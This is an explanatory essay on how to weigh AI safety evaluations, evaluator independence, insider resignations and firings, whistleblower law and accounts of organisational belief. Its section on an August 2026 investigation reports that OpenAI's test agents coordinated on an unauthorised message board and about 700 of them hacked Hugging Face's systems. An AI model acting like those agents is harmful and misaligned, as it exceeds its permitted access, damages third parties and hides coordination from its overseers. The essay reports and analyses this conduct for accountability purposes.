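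Other readers defended developing evaluations before passing laws. Legislators find it hard to require a test that does not exist, so evaluators who develop one make a later law easier to write. One reader compared this with American drug regulation, which required manufacturers to prove that their drugs were both safe and effective only from 1962, after a public outcry and decades of weaker rules. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that evaluations crowd out regulation, but it becomes less convincing each year that companies can ignore the results. People who expect very dangerous AI soon may also think that waiting decades would take too long.

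On independence, the defenders said that expertise is scarce, that banks and their regulators also swap staff, and that critics should judge evaluators by what they do instead of whom they know. One was annoyed that the critic had mentioned that a former head of safety at the US government's institute had shared a house with Anthropic's chief executive nine years earlier. Another reader thought the shared house did matter, because evaluators and companies belong to one social circle with similar beliefs, and wanted at least some competent evaluators from outside it. A house shared that long ago is very weak evidence about any individual, but if nearly every evaluator has such ties, they may all overlook the same things.

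METR's conduct answers some of the criticism. It refuses the companies' money, and by 2026 it was publishing reports on them, which it had no right to do in its early work. In July 2026 it also called on AI companies to keep systematic records of their agents' misbehaviour and investigate the worst incidents in depth. METR would ideally have independent researchers run or at least review those investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An organisation subordinate to the companies would be unlikely to propose this, though the proposal would also create more work for METR.

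### The August 2026 investigation at OpenAI

The proposal got a partial trial almost immediately. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look into the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

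The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had planned on two, at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, first to clear up questions about how it had assembled the data and then to give them a fuller set of records. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought. This was too much to read in the time, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. They learned only on the third visit that a word they had taken for the name of a project phase was an agent's name, a mistake they would probably have published if their access had ended after the first two days.

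OpenAI limited the scope to events from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the team read dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 July as the start, which matches most of the transcripts but not the scope. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's handling of its investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. So the team could report on how the agents behaved but not on how well the company's managers did. The team also didn't see OpenAI's own 37-page report before it came out, so they couldn't check it.

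METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The team probably couldn't have analysed so much material without it. But many nonprofits would consider a contribution of that size a large grant, and a reader who knew only that METR took no money would be unaware of it.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed at the start that the report could describe the general terms of the engagement, and that OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others. They stated that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators revised them for structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

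In a footnote, the investigators explained that METR depends on good relationships with companies. They were aware that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and this affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions. They stood by their substantive claims.

The footnote is unusually candid, and it describes how access can bias honest people. An evaluator might expect companies to invite it into ten investigations over the next few years if it is tactful, but only two if it is blunt. Even if it cares only about informing the public, it may reasonably decide that softening one paragraph is worth eight more investigations. But it will face the same choice in each of the ten, so the public may never get the blunt version. Readers of the August report should trust its facts more than its evaluative wording. For example,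 the investigators may well be right to praise OpenAI for being very forthcoming, but they had reasons to do so even if it wasn't.

One reader of the report's LessWrong page blamed OpenAI for this rather than the investigators, because the reader thought OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent investigation. Companies should instead give investigators the kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash, and legislators should consider requiring it after sufficiently serious incidents. The comparison is apt because an airline can't exclude crash investigators from future investigations.

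Evaluators who worked inside a company for months would probably avoid the misunderstandings that come with a six-day visit. They could also see what happened before an incident, which the August team mostly couldn't. But they would work alongside the people they were judging, and the company could still ask them to leave. Their position would be much stronger if the company had agreed in advance to a fixed term, a right to publish and a public explanation for any early departure. A law requiring outside audits would force companies to give auditors access, but if each company could choose and pay its own auditor, the auditor would still have a reason to please the company.

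### What a report should disclose

A reader can't remove any of these pressures but can find out which ones applied. A trustworthy evaluation should answer the following questions, preferably on its first page:

- What did the company provide, including free use of its models, and how much was it worth? What share of the evaluator's budget came from the company, and are the two discussing further work?
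- Who owns the test questions, and who had seen the questions or the answers before the test?
- Which version of the model did the evaluators test, for how long, and could they read its reasoning?
- Who chose the questions and the dates, and what did the company rule out?
- Who could remove material, ask for changes or delay publication, and did they?
- Do any of the staff own shares in the company, have they worked there, or are they applying for jobs there?
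- Has the evaluator done other work for this company that it hasn't published?

The last question is easy to forget. If a company commissions five evaluations and lets the evaluators publish only the two most favourable, both reports could meet every other test on the list and still mislead readers.

Changes of emphasis and tone are the hardest for outsiders to judge, because they can't compare the published report with a draft full of confidential material. An evaluator could give its draft to a trusted third party before the company sees it. After the report was published, the third party would compare the two versions and publish a few sentences on what had changed, without revealing the company's secrets.

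## What current and former staff report

Staff see how a company makes decisions, which investigators can't observe in a six-day visit, even if they can read its records. Staff know whether a safety objection delayed a launch or was only discussed for ten minutes in a meeting, and whether a team got the chips that managers had promised it. Papers and safety frameworks contain very little of this information.

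Each employee sees only part of the organisation. Someone who trains models may not know what the board discussed, and managers can keep a plan from most of the staff. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, complains in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that Anthropic promoted a draft federal AI bill so privately that even insiders would have found it hard to object. So the first question about any witness is what that person was in a position to see.

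### The 2024 departures from OpenAI

When Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) also quotes him as saying that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time. He also complained that his team had been "struggling for compute" despite the company's pledge, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

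Leike's complaint about computing power is better evidence than his remark about the safety culture. He ran the team, so he knew what it had asked for and what it got, and Fortune's six sources later supported him. The remark about safety culture is a judgement on the whole company, and a colleague in another department might honestly have disagreed. OpenAI said it was closing the team to integrate its members "more deeply across its research efforts".

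Leike soon joined Anthropic, a direct competitor. He may already have been considering the move when he published his reasons for leaving, and people rarely speak well of an employer they are leaving for a competitor.

Transformer counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left OpenAI, and Fortune (2024) later reported that around half of the company's safety-focused staff had gone by August. These counts combine very different departures. Transformer's eight include Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, whom OpenAI reportedly fired for allegedly leaking information. Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, said they had lost confidence in the company. Others gave no public reason. That August, Fortune named eight more people who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman, who went to Anthropic to concentrate on safety.

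People in safety jobs can also leave for reasons that have little to do with safety. OpenAI's head of safety left in August 2026, around the same time as its head of ethics, its chief futurist and its chief revenue officer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributes the company's personnel changes mainly to strategy, as OpenAI was trying to catch up with Anthropic in sales to businesses. A company would prefer that explanation, but readers should not treat a resignation as a protest until the person who resigned has described it that way.

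### Exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

Kokotajlo said he had given up equity to be able to criticise OpenAI. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper explained in Vox that OpenAI asked people who were leaving to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares that had already vested, which for many employees were worth far more than their savings.

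Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said that the clause should never have been there, that he hadn't known about it and that he was embarrassed. Vox then published company documents, bearing his signature, that gave OpenAI this power. This doesn't prove that he lied, since executives sign things they haven't read, but not having read them is a weak defence for someone who wants the public to trust his oversight of a dangerous technology. Within days OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their vested equity, and released them from the promise unless the company had made the same promise in return.

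Anthropic had a milder version of the problem. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained promises not to criticise the company, and said Anthropic would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

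- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no financial punishment for it
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- a culture in which staff may criticise the company openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

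The fourth is the most demanding for companies, because the employee would decide when the other routes had failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and already had an anonymous hotline. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI all withheld their names, so they evidently didn't find the hotline reassuring enough.

### Resignations in 2026

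Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026. In posts that more than 100 million people had seen by the next day, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were caught in a race because they believed no rival would behave as responsibly.

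Coxon's sincerity is hard to doubt, because he gave up money to say this. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. He still owned equity in OpenAI, so he might have gained a little from embarrassing Anthropic alone, but he was at least as critical of OpenAI.

*'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) refers in its headline to what he saw in three years at the lab, but the three years cover both companies, and he had spent only four months at Anthropic. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also told the Wall Street Journal, in an article that To Vima republished, that he had found Anthropic's safety efforts earnest. Readers who took his resignation as a report of misconduct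 at Anthropic had therefore misunderstood him. He was making an argument about where competition leads, and someone who had never worked there could have made most of it.

Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press. Two Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, responded publicly and agreed with part of what Coxon had said. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Marks stressed that he was speaking for himself and wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Both confirmed what people at AI companies believe about the danger, and Marks also agreed that commercial pressure and fear of rivals kept the companies building AI. Neither researcher reported a particular decision in which Anthropic had ignored a warning.

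Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team and left around August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) says he was disturbed by how much it seemed to take for Anthropic to make any decision that might put it behind. Only someone inside could observe this, though the letter describes no particular meeting. He also gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for letting outside evaluators work inside the company, delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. Such praise makes a critic more believable, because someone who only wanted to do damage would leave it out.

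He also describes a bias that affects people who stay. If Anthropic's work is justified because its competitors can't be trusted, its employees have a reason to think badly of those competitors, and he says he didn't see how much this had influenced him until he left. That seems plausible, but he then spent three months in hundreds of conversations with people at other laboratories, AI safety researchers and journalists, so he may have replaced Anthropic's shared assumptions with theirs.

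Alex Turner's resignation from Google DeepMind is more informative about whether objections change decisions. He left over a Pentagon contract that he believed lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* says he had first gathered more than 250 employees behind a petition and sent the laboratory's leaders a 25-page alternative. Google replied that it still opposed domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner answered that these commitments weren't binding. The case has a specific proposal and a known outcome, and anyone who could read the contract could settle most of the dispute.

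Some resignations provide little evidence about the employer. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, left in February 2026 planning to study poetry, and warned that the world was in peril from a series of interconnected crises.

### The firings at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. All three had argued inside the company for keeping models' reasoning visible to the people who monitor them.

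OpenAI had been looking for the source of a September article about the design of its Astra model. It suspected the three safety researchers of passing details to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the attack, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. OpenAI's security officers asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to disappear. A week later, the company called them to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

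The researchers deny leaking. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, Balesni said the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a hint that he had given away intellectual property. In a letter to the company's safety committees, the three warned that their dismissal would make colleagues afraid to speak freely.

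OpenAI's research leaders replied that the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information. They said the inquiry had found a significant breach of trust beyond anything in the letter, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the full statement, which gives no details because the company generally keeps employment matters private.

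Wiblin thinks the reasons were probably a pretext, since each researcher heard a different one. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because three people could each break a policy in a different way, and a single leak inquiry would explain why the meetings took place at the same time. Disappearing messages don't settle the question either, since both a leaker and a security-conscious researcher would use them.

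Both sides may also be partly right. A manager who is tired of an employee's objections may look harder for a broken rule, and may find one. Only OpenAI can usefully compare the three with staff who handled information in the same way but had never annoyed anybody. The company could still give the three a written explanation and let them decide whether to publish it, which would answer the point about privacy.

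Clear rules about talking to evaluators would help too. In its agreement to give METR's staff "employee-like access", Anthropic tells its employees to share information with them, apart from certain categories such as the design of its models. Employees who read the agreement know roughly what they can share.

Whatever OpenAI's reasons for the firings, Wang worries that employees will now be too afraid to tell auditors what is really going on (The Hans India, *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*). If she is right, a lack of complaints from OpenAI's staff should reassure outsiders less than it did before.

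### What resignations are worth as evidence

People who speak publicly are an unusual sample of AI company staff, because satisfied staff rarely write open letters. An exception came in November 2023, when about 95% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter demanding Altman's return after the board dismissed him. Leike, Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner apparently didn't sign. But the signatories had jobs and equity to protect, and anyone who declined risked standing out.

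Dissatisfied staff have reasons to keep quiet as well. They may own shares, be bound by confidentiality or still hope to persuade a manager. A reader who sees five critics and no defenders can't tell whether the thousands of other staff are content or holding back criticism.

Some invented figures can show how much the number of public resignations tells us. Suppose that careful companies average 1.2 resignations a year over safety, because some people will decide that nobody should build this technology, while careless companies of the same size average three. If people decide independently, the number of resignations follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counting unconnected events that happen at a steady average rate. The likelihood ratio in favour of carelessness after $n$ resignations is then

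$$\left(\frac{3}{1.2}\right)^n e^{-(3-1.2)} \approx 0.165 \times 2.5^n$$

| Resignations in a year | Likelihood ratio | Chance of carelessness, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 14% |
| 1 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 2 | 1.03 | 51% |
| 3 | 2.6 | 72% |
| 5 | 16 | 94% |

On these figures, a single resignation is mildly reassuring, because a careless company would usually have had more. Five independent resignations would be damning. But if five close colleagues resign after the company closes a team, their resignations are closer to one event than to five.

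Exit agreements change this calculation. If they silence nine in ten would-be critics at both kinds of company, the averages fall to 0.12 and 0.3. A year without any resignations then has a ratio of 0.84 instead of 0.17, so it offers little reassurance. One resignation has a ratio of 2.1 instead of 0.41. OpenAI's agreements therefore hid some criticism and made all its former employees' silence much weaker evidence, even the silence of those who had no complaints. They also made Kokotajlo's decision to speak more significant.

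Counting resignations over AI safety is a poor way to rank companies, because the usual rate is unknown and depends on whom a company hires. A company with no safety researchers will have no resignations among them, while Anthropic recruits people who worry about AI and are therefore more likely to resign over it.

A specific claim can be much stronger evidence than any of this. Suppose an employee reports that managers cut a required safety test from two weeks to two days. Somebody might make that claim in 20% of cases where it was true and, through misunderstanding or spite, in 4% of cases where it was false. The report is then five times as likely if the claim is true, so a reader who started at 50% should move to 83%. Now suppose the employee also publishes the test schedule and the email that ordered the change, which might happen in perhaps 5% of true cases and 0.05% of false ones.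 That ratio is 100, and the same reader should be 99% sure. The documents show only that managers shortened this test, though, and a reader would need more evidence to conclude that the company is careless in general.

Little of the testimony from 2024 and 2026 meets that standard. The claims about OpenAI's exit agreements do, because Vox had the documents and OpenAI changed its policy within days. Leike's complaint about computing power was specific and other people supported it, but nobody has published the budget. Coxon mostly described what he feared. Korbak gave a specific account of his dismissal, but he says OpenAI put nothing in writing.

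California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed the attack on "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth". This is an allegation by one side in a lawsuit, not staff testimony. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). If the case goes ahead, employees may have to answer questions under oath about how the company approved its tests.

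### Speaking in public or pressing the case inside

Safety researchers disagree about what a worried employee should do. In one long public exchange, a Google DeepMind researcher defended working quietly from within a company to a campaigner who wants all AI companies to stop.

The researcher thought that most safety staff have no public profile, so the colleagues they hope to persuade, who read internal memos and company-wide chat channels, would never notice a public statement. A statement could also cause bad press and lead senior managers to see safety researchers as troublemakers. That would make it harder to get a safer training technique adopted, which the researcher considered far more valuable than an interview. The researcher also doubted that a few more names would sway politicians who had already heard warnings from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern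 AI.

The campaigner saw a big difference between a company saying "there is a lot of risk" and one saying "please stop everyone, including us". Elected officials had noticed that the laboratories weren't asking to be stopped, and concluded that they couldn't really believe there was a lot of risk. Researchers who give cheerful interviews about their technical work leave listeners thinking that the scientists have things under control. The campaigner suggested that researchers mention in every interview, almost as an aside, that the race is insane and that it would be better if everyone stopped. The campaigner added that a researcher whose employer forbade even that should leave and say why.

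A former OpenAI researcher agreed with the campaigner. While he worked there, he felt vaguely afraid of speaking publicly, even during a period when he hardly cared whether he kept the job. He came to think that quiet influence achieves little in the long run, because nearly everyone is watching what others are willing to say.

The researcher at Google DeepMind admitted that companies often insist on the right to edit podcasts, and that an employee who causes trouble is likely to lose permission to give interviews. The researcher advised audiences to assume that employees giving interviews are not fully speaking their minds, and journalists should take that advice. An interview with a company's safety researcher is decent evidence about the research, but poor evidence about whether the researcher thinks the company should be doing it.

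Wiblin argues that staff should both object loudly inside their companies and sometimes resign and speak out, because companies fear losing the people they need. He cites Anthropic's draft bill, which would have stopped states from imposing many of their own rules on AI companies. After a public outcry, Anthropic said it would rewrite that part, though Wiblin thinks the planned changes fall short. The case shows that outside pressure can change a company's position, but not what quiet objections would have achieved. Successful quiet objections are also harder to count because nobody announces them.

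The risks of speaking out also seem to vary. Hubinger and Marks agreed with Coxon under their own names while employed at Anthropic, and more than 1,300 people at the leading laboratories signed a letter in July 2026 asking for ways to slow AI development. Criticising an industry along with a thousand colleagues is much safer than accusing one's own manager of something specific, but outsiders most need to hear these specific accusations.

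### Legal protection and published policies

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives some employees of companies that build the largest models a right to report dangers. A company may not punish them for reporting, or use a contract to silence them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The largest companies must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

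The law has two large gaps. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a problem by chance may not be covered. It also protects only reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, managers and colleagues with the power to investigate, not reports to journalists, the public or outside evaluators. The law therefore still has no equivalent of the fourth principle of the Right to Warn letter. It would probably protect Korbak, Balesni and Wang more for their complaints to managers than for anything they told METR or another outside researcher.

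Some companies publish their internal rules. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over exit agreements. Good rules are no guarantee, as Meta's treatment of its critic showed. It would be more useful to publish how many concerns staff raised each year, how many changed a decision, and how many of the people who raised them still worked there two years later.

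No leading AI company appears to publish regular survey results on whether its staff trust its safety decisions. Anthropic has published a survey on how its engineers use Claude, so staff surveys as such are not too sensitive to release. An outside body could ask every employee, anonymously, whether they had seen a safety objection change a decision in the past year and whether they would feel safe making one. It would have to publish the response rate, because the results would be unrepresentative if only contented staff answered, a problem open letters also have when only angry staff sign them.

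## Attributing a view to an organisation whose staff disagree

People mean several different things when they say that an organisation believes something, so even a perfect staff survey wouldn't settle what a company believes. Suppose 60% of its employees say AI development should slow down, while its chief executive tells a Senate committee that it shouldn't. A journalist could defend either "Company thinks AI is moving too fast" or "Company opposes slowdown" as a headline.

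### Three accounts of group belief

The simplest account is that a group believes whatever most of its members believe. Anthony Quinton, a British philosopher, argued for something close to this in the 1970s. On this account, anyone can find out what a group believes with a survey, but some of the results are odd. If most of METR's staff prefer tea to coffee, then METR as an organisation prefers tea. A new recruit in the sales department also has as much say over a company's view of deceptive models as the head of alignment.

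The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks a group believes something when its members have jointly committed themselves to accepting it as a body. In one of her examples, a poetry discussion group settles on an interpretation of a poem. Some members, or even all of them, may privately prefer another reading, but if one of them later contradicts the agreed interpretation without adding "personally", the others are entitled to object. This helps to explain why employees so often write "speaking only for myself" to tell readers that they are speaking outside the joint commitment. Gilbert's account works well for a seminar or a small board, but it is harder to apply to a company of 5,000 people, most of whom have agreed only to an employment contract.

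In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit treat an organisation's view as whatever its procedure for forming views produces. The procedure might be a board vote or the chief executive signing a policy. The result is an organisational position, as distinct from the personal views of staff. Outsiders can often find this position in a dated document, which makes it the easiest kind of belief to attribute accurately. But most of the people who took part in the procedure may disagree with the result.

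### The discursive dilemma

Suppose three directors of a nonprofit have to decide whether it should call for a halt to AI development. They agree that it should if AI will probably cause a catastrophe without a halt and governments could enforce one, but not if either claim is false.

| Director | Catastrophe is likely without a halt | Governments could enforce a halt | We should call for a halt |
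|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but a majority accepts each claim and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from both. Pettit called this the discursive dilemma. It generalises a problem that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had noticed in courts with several judges.

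The board could vote separately on whether the danger is real and whether a halt is enforceable, and accept whatever follows. The nonprofit would then call for a halt, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. If the board instead voted only on whether to call for a halt, the nonprofit would stay silent, but it couldn't give a reason that most directors accept, because most think the danger is real and most think a halt is enforceable.

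A journalist who interviewed all three directors after a vote on the claims would find that two of them opposed the official position, and might suspect the nonprofit of misrepresenting its board. That suspicion would be unfair if the directors had agreed on the voting procedure beforehand.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure for combining members' opinions can accept every consistent combination of individual opinions, treat all members equally, settle each question by the same rule from members' opinions on that question alone, and always reach a complete and consistent set of answers. A board that works out its conclusion from its votes on the supporting claims doesn't settle the conclusion from members' opinions on it alone, and a board that lets the chair decide doesn't treat members equally.

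Voting on the claims also tempts directors to misreport their opinions. Ben thinks a catastrophe is likely, but he can block the call for a halt by voting as if he didn't. The minutes would then record that the board doubted a catastrophe was likely, even though two of its three members believed it was. Anyone who relied on the minutes for the organisation's view of risk would be misled.

If each director were equally likely to accept or reject each claim, and decided independently, a board of three would end up in this position about 9% of the time (6 of the 64 possible combinations). It can happen far more often in a large workforce. Suppose each of 1,000 employees has a 60% chance of accepting each claim. About 600 will accept each one, but if the two opinions are independent, only about 360 will accept both. Real opinions aren't independent, so the share who accept both could be anything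 from 20% to 60%. Majorities for "AI is dangerous" and "a halt is possible" therefore don't show that most employees want a halt, and a pollster has to ask them that directly.

### How a company can lie when few of its staff do

Jennifer Lackey, in *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021), objects to both Gilbert's account and List and Pettit's. She describes a tobacco company whose directors all know that smoking is dangerous, but formally adopt the position that it is safe because this helps sales. The directors have jointly accepted the claim and followed the company's procedure. If group belief requires nothing more, the company sincerely believes that smoking is safe, and its advertisements aren't lies. Lackey thinks any account with this result must be wrong.

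She ties a group's beliefs more closely to those of its operative members, the people with authority over the matter. Roughly, a group believes something if enough of its operative members really believe it and their reasons don't contradict each other. A group lies when it states something it believes to be false, intending to deceive.

A company can lie with only a few of its staff taking part. Suppose five executives at a company of 5,000 know that a model failed a safety test, and approve a statement that it passed. The press officer who reads out the statement believes it, as does everyone else at the company. The company has lied, although 99.9% of its staff are sincere. The honesty of a company's researchers is therefore weaker evidence for its public statements than it might seem.

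A defender of Gilbert could answer that the tobacco directors have agreed only to *say* that smoking is safe, and would not rely on that claim when, for example, buying life insurance for their staff. This suggests a test for AI companies. If a company says its model is harmless but keeps it away from its own sensitive systems, its leaders probably don't believe the statement.

Which of these accounts is right depends on the purpose. A recruit who wants to know what future colleagues think needs the majority view, an official who wants to hold a company to a commitment needs its organisational position, and anyone judging sincerity needs to find out what the operative members believe. Many arguments about what AI safety organisations think arise because people use different accounts without noticing.

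### GiveWell and the student programme

GiveWell's 2011 interview with the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, led to an argument about whether GiveWell had interviewed the Institute at all. A supporter called GiveWell's description of the conversation "a complete lie". The main interviewee, Jasen Murray, had been running a summer programme for students and supposedly knew nothing about the Institute's funding needs. The supporter compared this to interviewing a random boy scout and then complaining that he couldn't explain the finances of the Boy Scouts of America. The supporter believed that Holden Karnofsky had personally chosen Murray, and that none of the Institute's leaders had seen the notes before GiveWell published them.

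Karnofsky replied that he had asked Michael Vassar, then the Institute's president, whom he should meet, and Vassar had put him in touch with Murray. At least two other people had joined the conversation, one of them a donor to the Institute. Murray had commented on the notes and asked Karnofsky to run them past Vassar and another colleague, who both sent corrections that GiveWell used. Karnofsky offered to hold another conversation and publish new notes. The supporter thanked him and admitted they hadn't known any of this.

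On List and Pettit's account, GiveWell was clearly right. The Institute's president had chosen the speaker and corrected the text, and few interviews come closer to an organisation's own procedure. The supporter still had a reasonable point, because an organisation can authorise someone to speak for it who doesn't know the answers. Donors who read the notes needed to know that the main speaker ran a student programme. If Murray was vague about money, that was better evidence that the Institute had chosen its speaker badly than that it had no financial plans.

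### Epoch AI's neutrality

Epoch AI, the research nonprofit that built the FrontierMath benchmark, says that its staff are split on whether advancing AI will ultimately be good for the world, and that the organisation is "decidedly neutral" on the question. It doesn't lobby or recommend policies, although it may point out a policy's consequences. For example, it might estimate how many developers a rule based on computing power would cover, and add that the government would have to raise the threshold to keep the number small.

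On the majority account, an organisation believes what most of its staff believe, so Epoch may have no belief to report here. Its neutrality is an organisational position that covers what it publishes under its own name. Epoch's work can still affect the pace of AI, and Epoch acknowledges that many of its projects may help to advance the technology.

In April 2025 three Epoch employees left to found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all human labour by building simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data for AI systems. One of them, Tamay Besiroglu, had explained the FrontierMath contract to the public. Epoch shared the announcement and wished them luck. Many people in the effective altruism community were upset, because they had thought of Epoch as a safety organisation and its largest funder was a grantmaker known for its concern about AI risk.

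Epoch's director then wrote that on balance he supported faster AI development, and that he worried more about concentration of power than about a violent takeover by AI. One commenter described this as Epoch's company culture. The director corrected this, saying that his views differed from those of his employees and of the organisation. He thought Epoch needed a range of opinions to work out what would happen. He had helped start Epoch to gather evidence about AI and AI risk, and had grown more sceptical of the risk as he learned more.

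The argument then turned to whether Epoch owed its donors anything. One commenter noted that Epoch was raising money in February 2023 to cover its work until September 2025, so after its outlook changed, it might have spent donations from people worried about safety. The commenter argued that a progressive campaign group that turned moderate shouldn't use progressives' donations to promote its new views, and that Epoch might similarly have a duty to return unspent money or pass it on. The commenter did not claim that Epoch had broken any such duty.

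Others answered that Epoch had never promised to reduce risk and that its donors had received the forecasts and data they paid for. At least one of Mechanize's founders had been open about holding unusual opinions for years. A critic replied that Epoch had sought donations and job applicants on the Effective Altruism Forum without warning readers that it might not share their concerns.

To show that Epoch misled its donors, someone would need to produce a statement Epoch made to them that was false at the time, such as a grant application that promised to slow down AI. Nobody in the discussion produced one. Coefficient Giving, which had by far the most money at stake, has continued to fund Epoch, with about $26 million in 2026 alone, so it evidently doesn't feel badly deceived. Smaller donors had less chance to ask questions, and some probably assumed that Epoch shared their concerns. Epoch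 benefited from this assumption whether or not it encouraged it, and a dated statement of neutrality in every appeal for money would have prevented the misunderstanding.

The director's opinions are still relevant despite his disclaimer. He has a large say in which projects Epoch takes on and whom it hires, so on Lackey's account he is an operative member if anyone at Epoch is. A reader can accept that Epoch is officially neutral and still check whether its choice of projects has moved towards his views.

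### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signers at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and more people signed in the following days. The signers asked the US government to back international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

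The signers of the letter asked for tools to slow down AI development if that ever becomes necessary, and Fortune (2026) reported this accurately. CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that the signers had urged the government to slow the pace of development. Some of them would like that, but they didn't ask for it in the letter.

A user called akrolsmir saved a copy of the list on the first day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Of the 1,134 signers, 267 were anonymous. Anthropic had 533 signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The signers included Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic a few weeks later, and Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI fired in October.

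Only a small minority of each company's staff had signed the letter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the writer Zvi, quotes a count from the same evening that compared the signatures with the number of employees on LinkedIn and found that 9.8% had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. The list therefore couldn't show what most employees thought. Those who hadn't signed didn't necessarily disagree, since many may not have seen the letter yet or may never sign anything.

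The seniority of the signers matters more than their number. They included Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. On Lackey's account, these people's beliefs count most.

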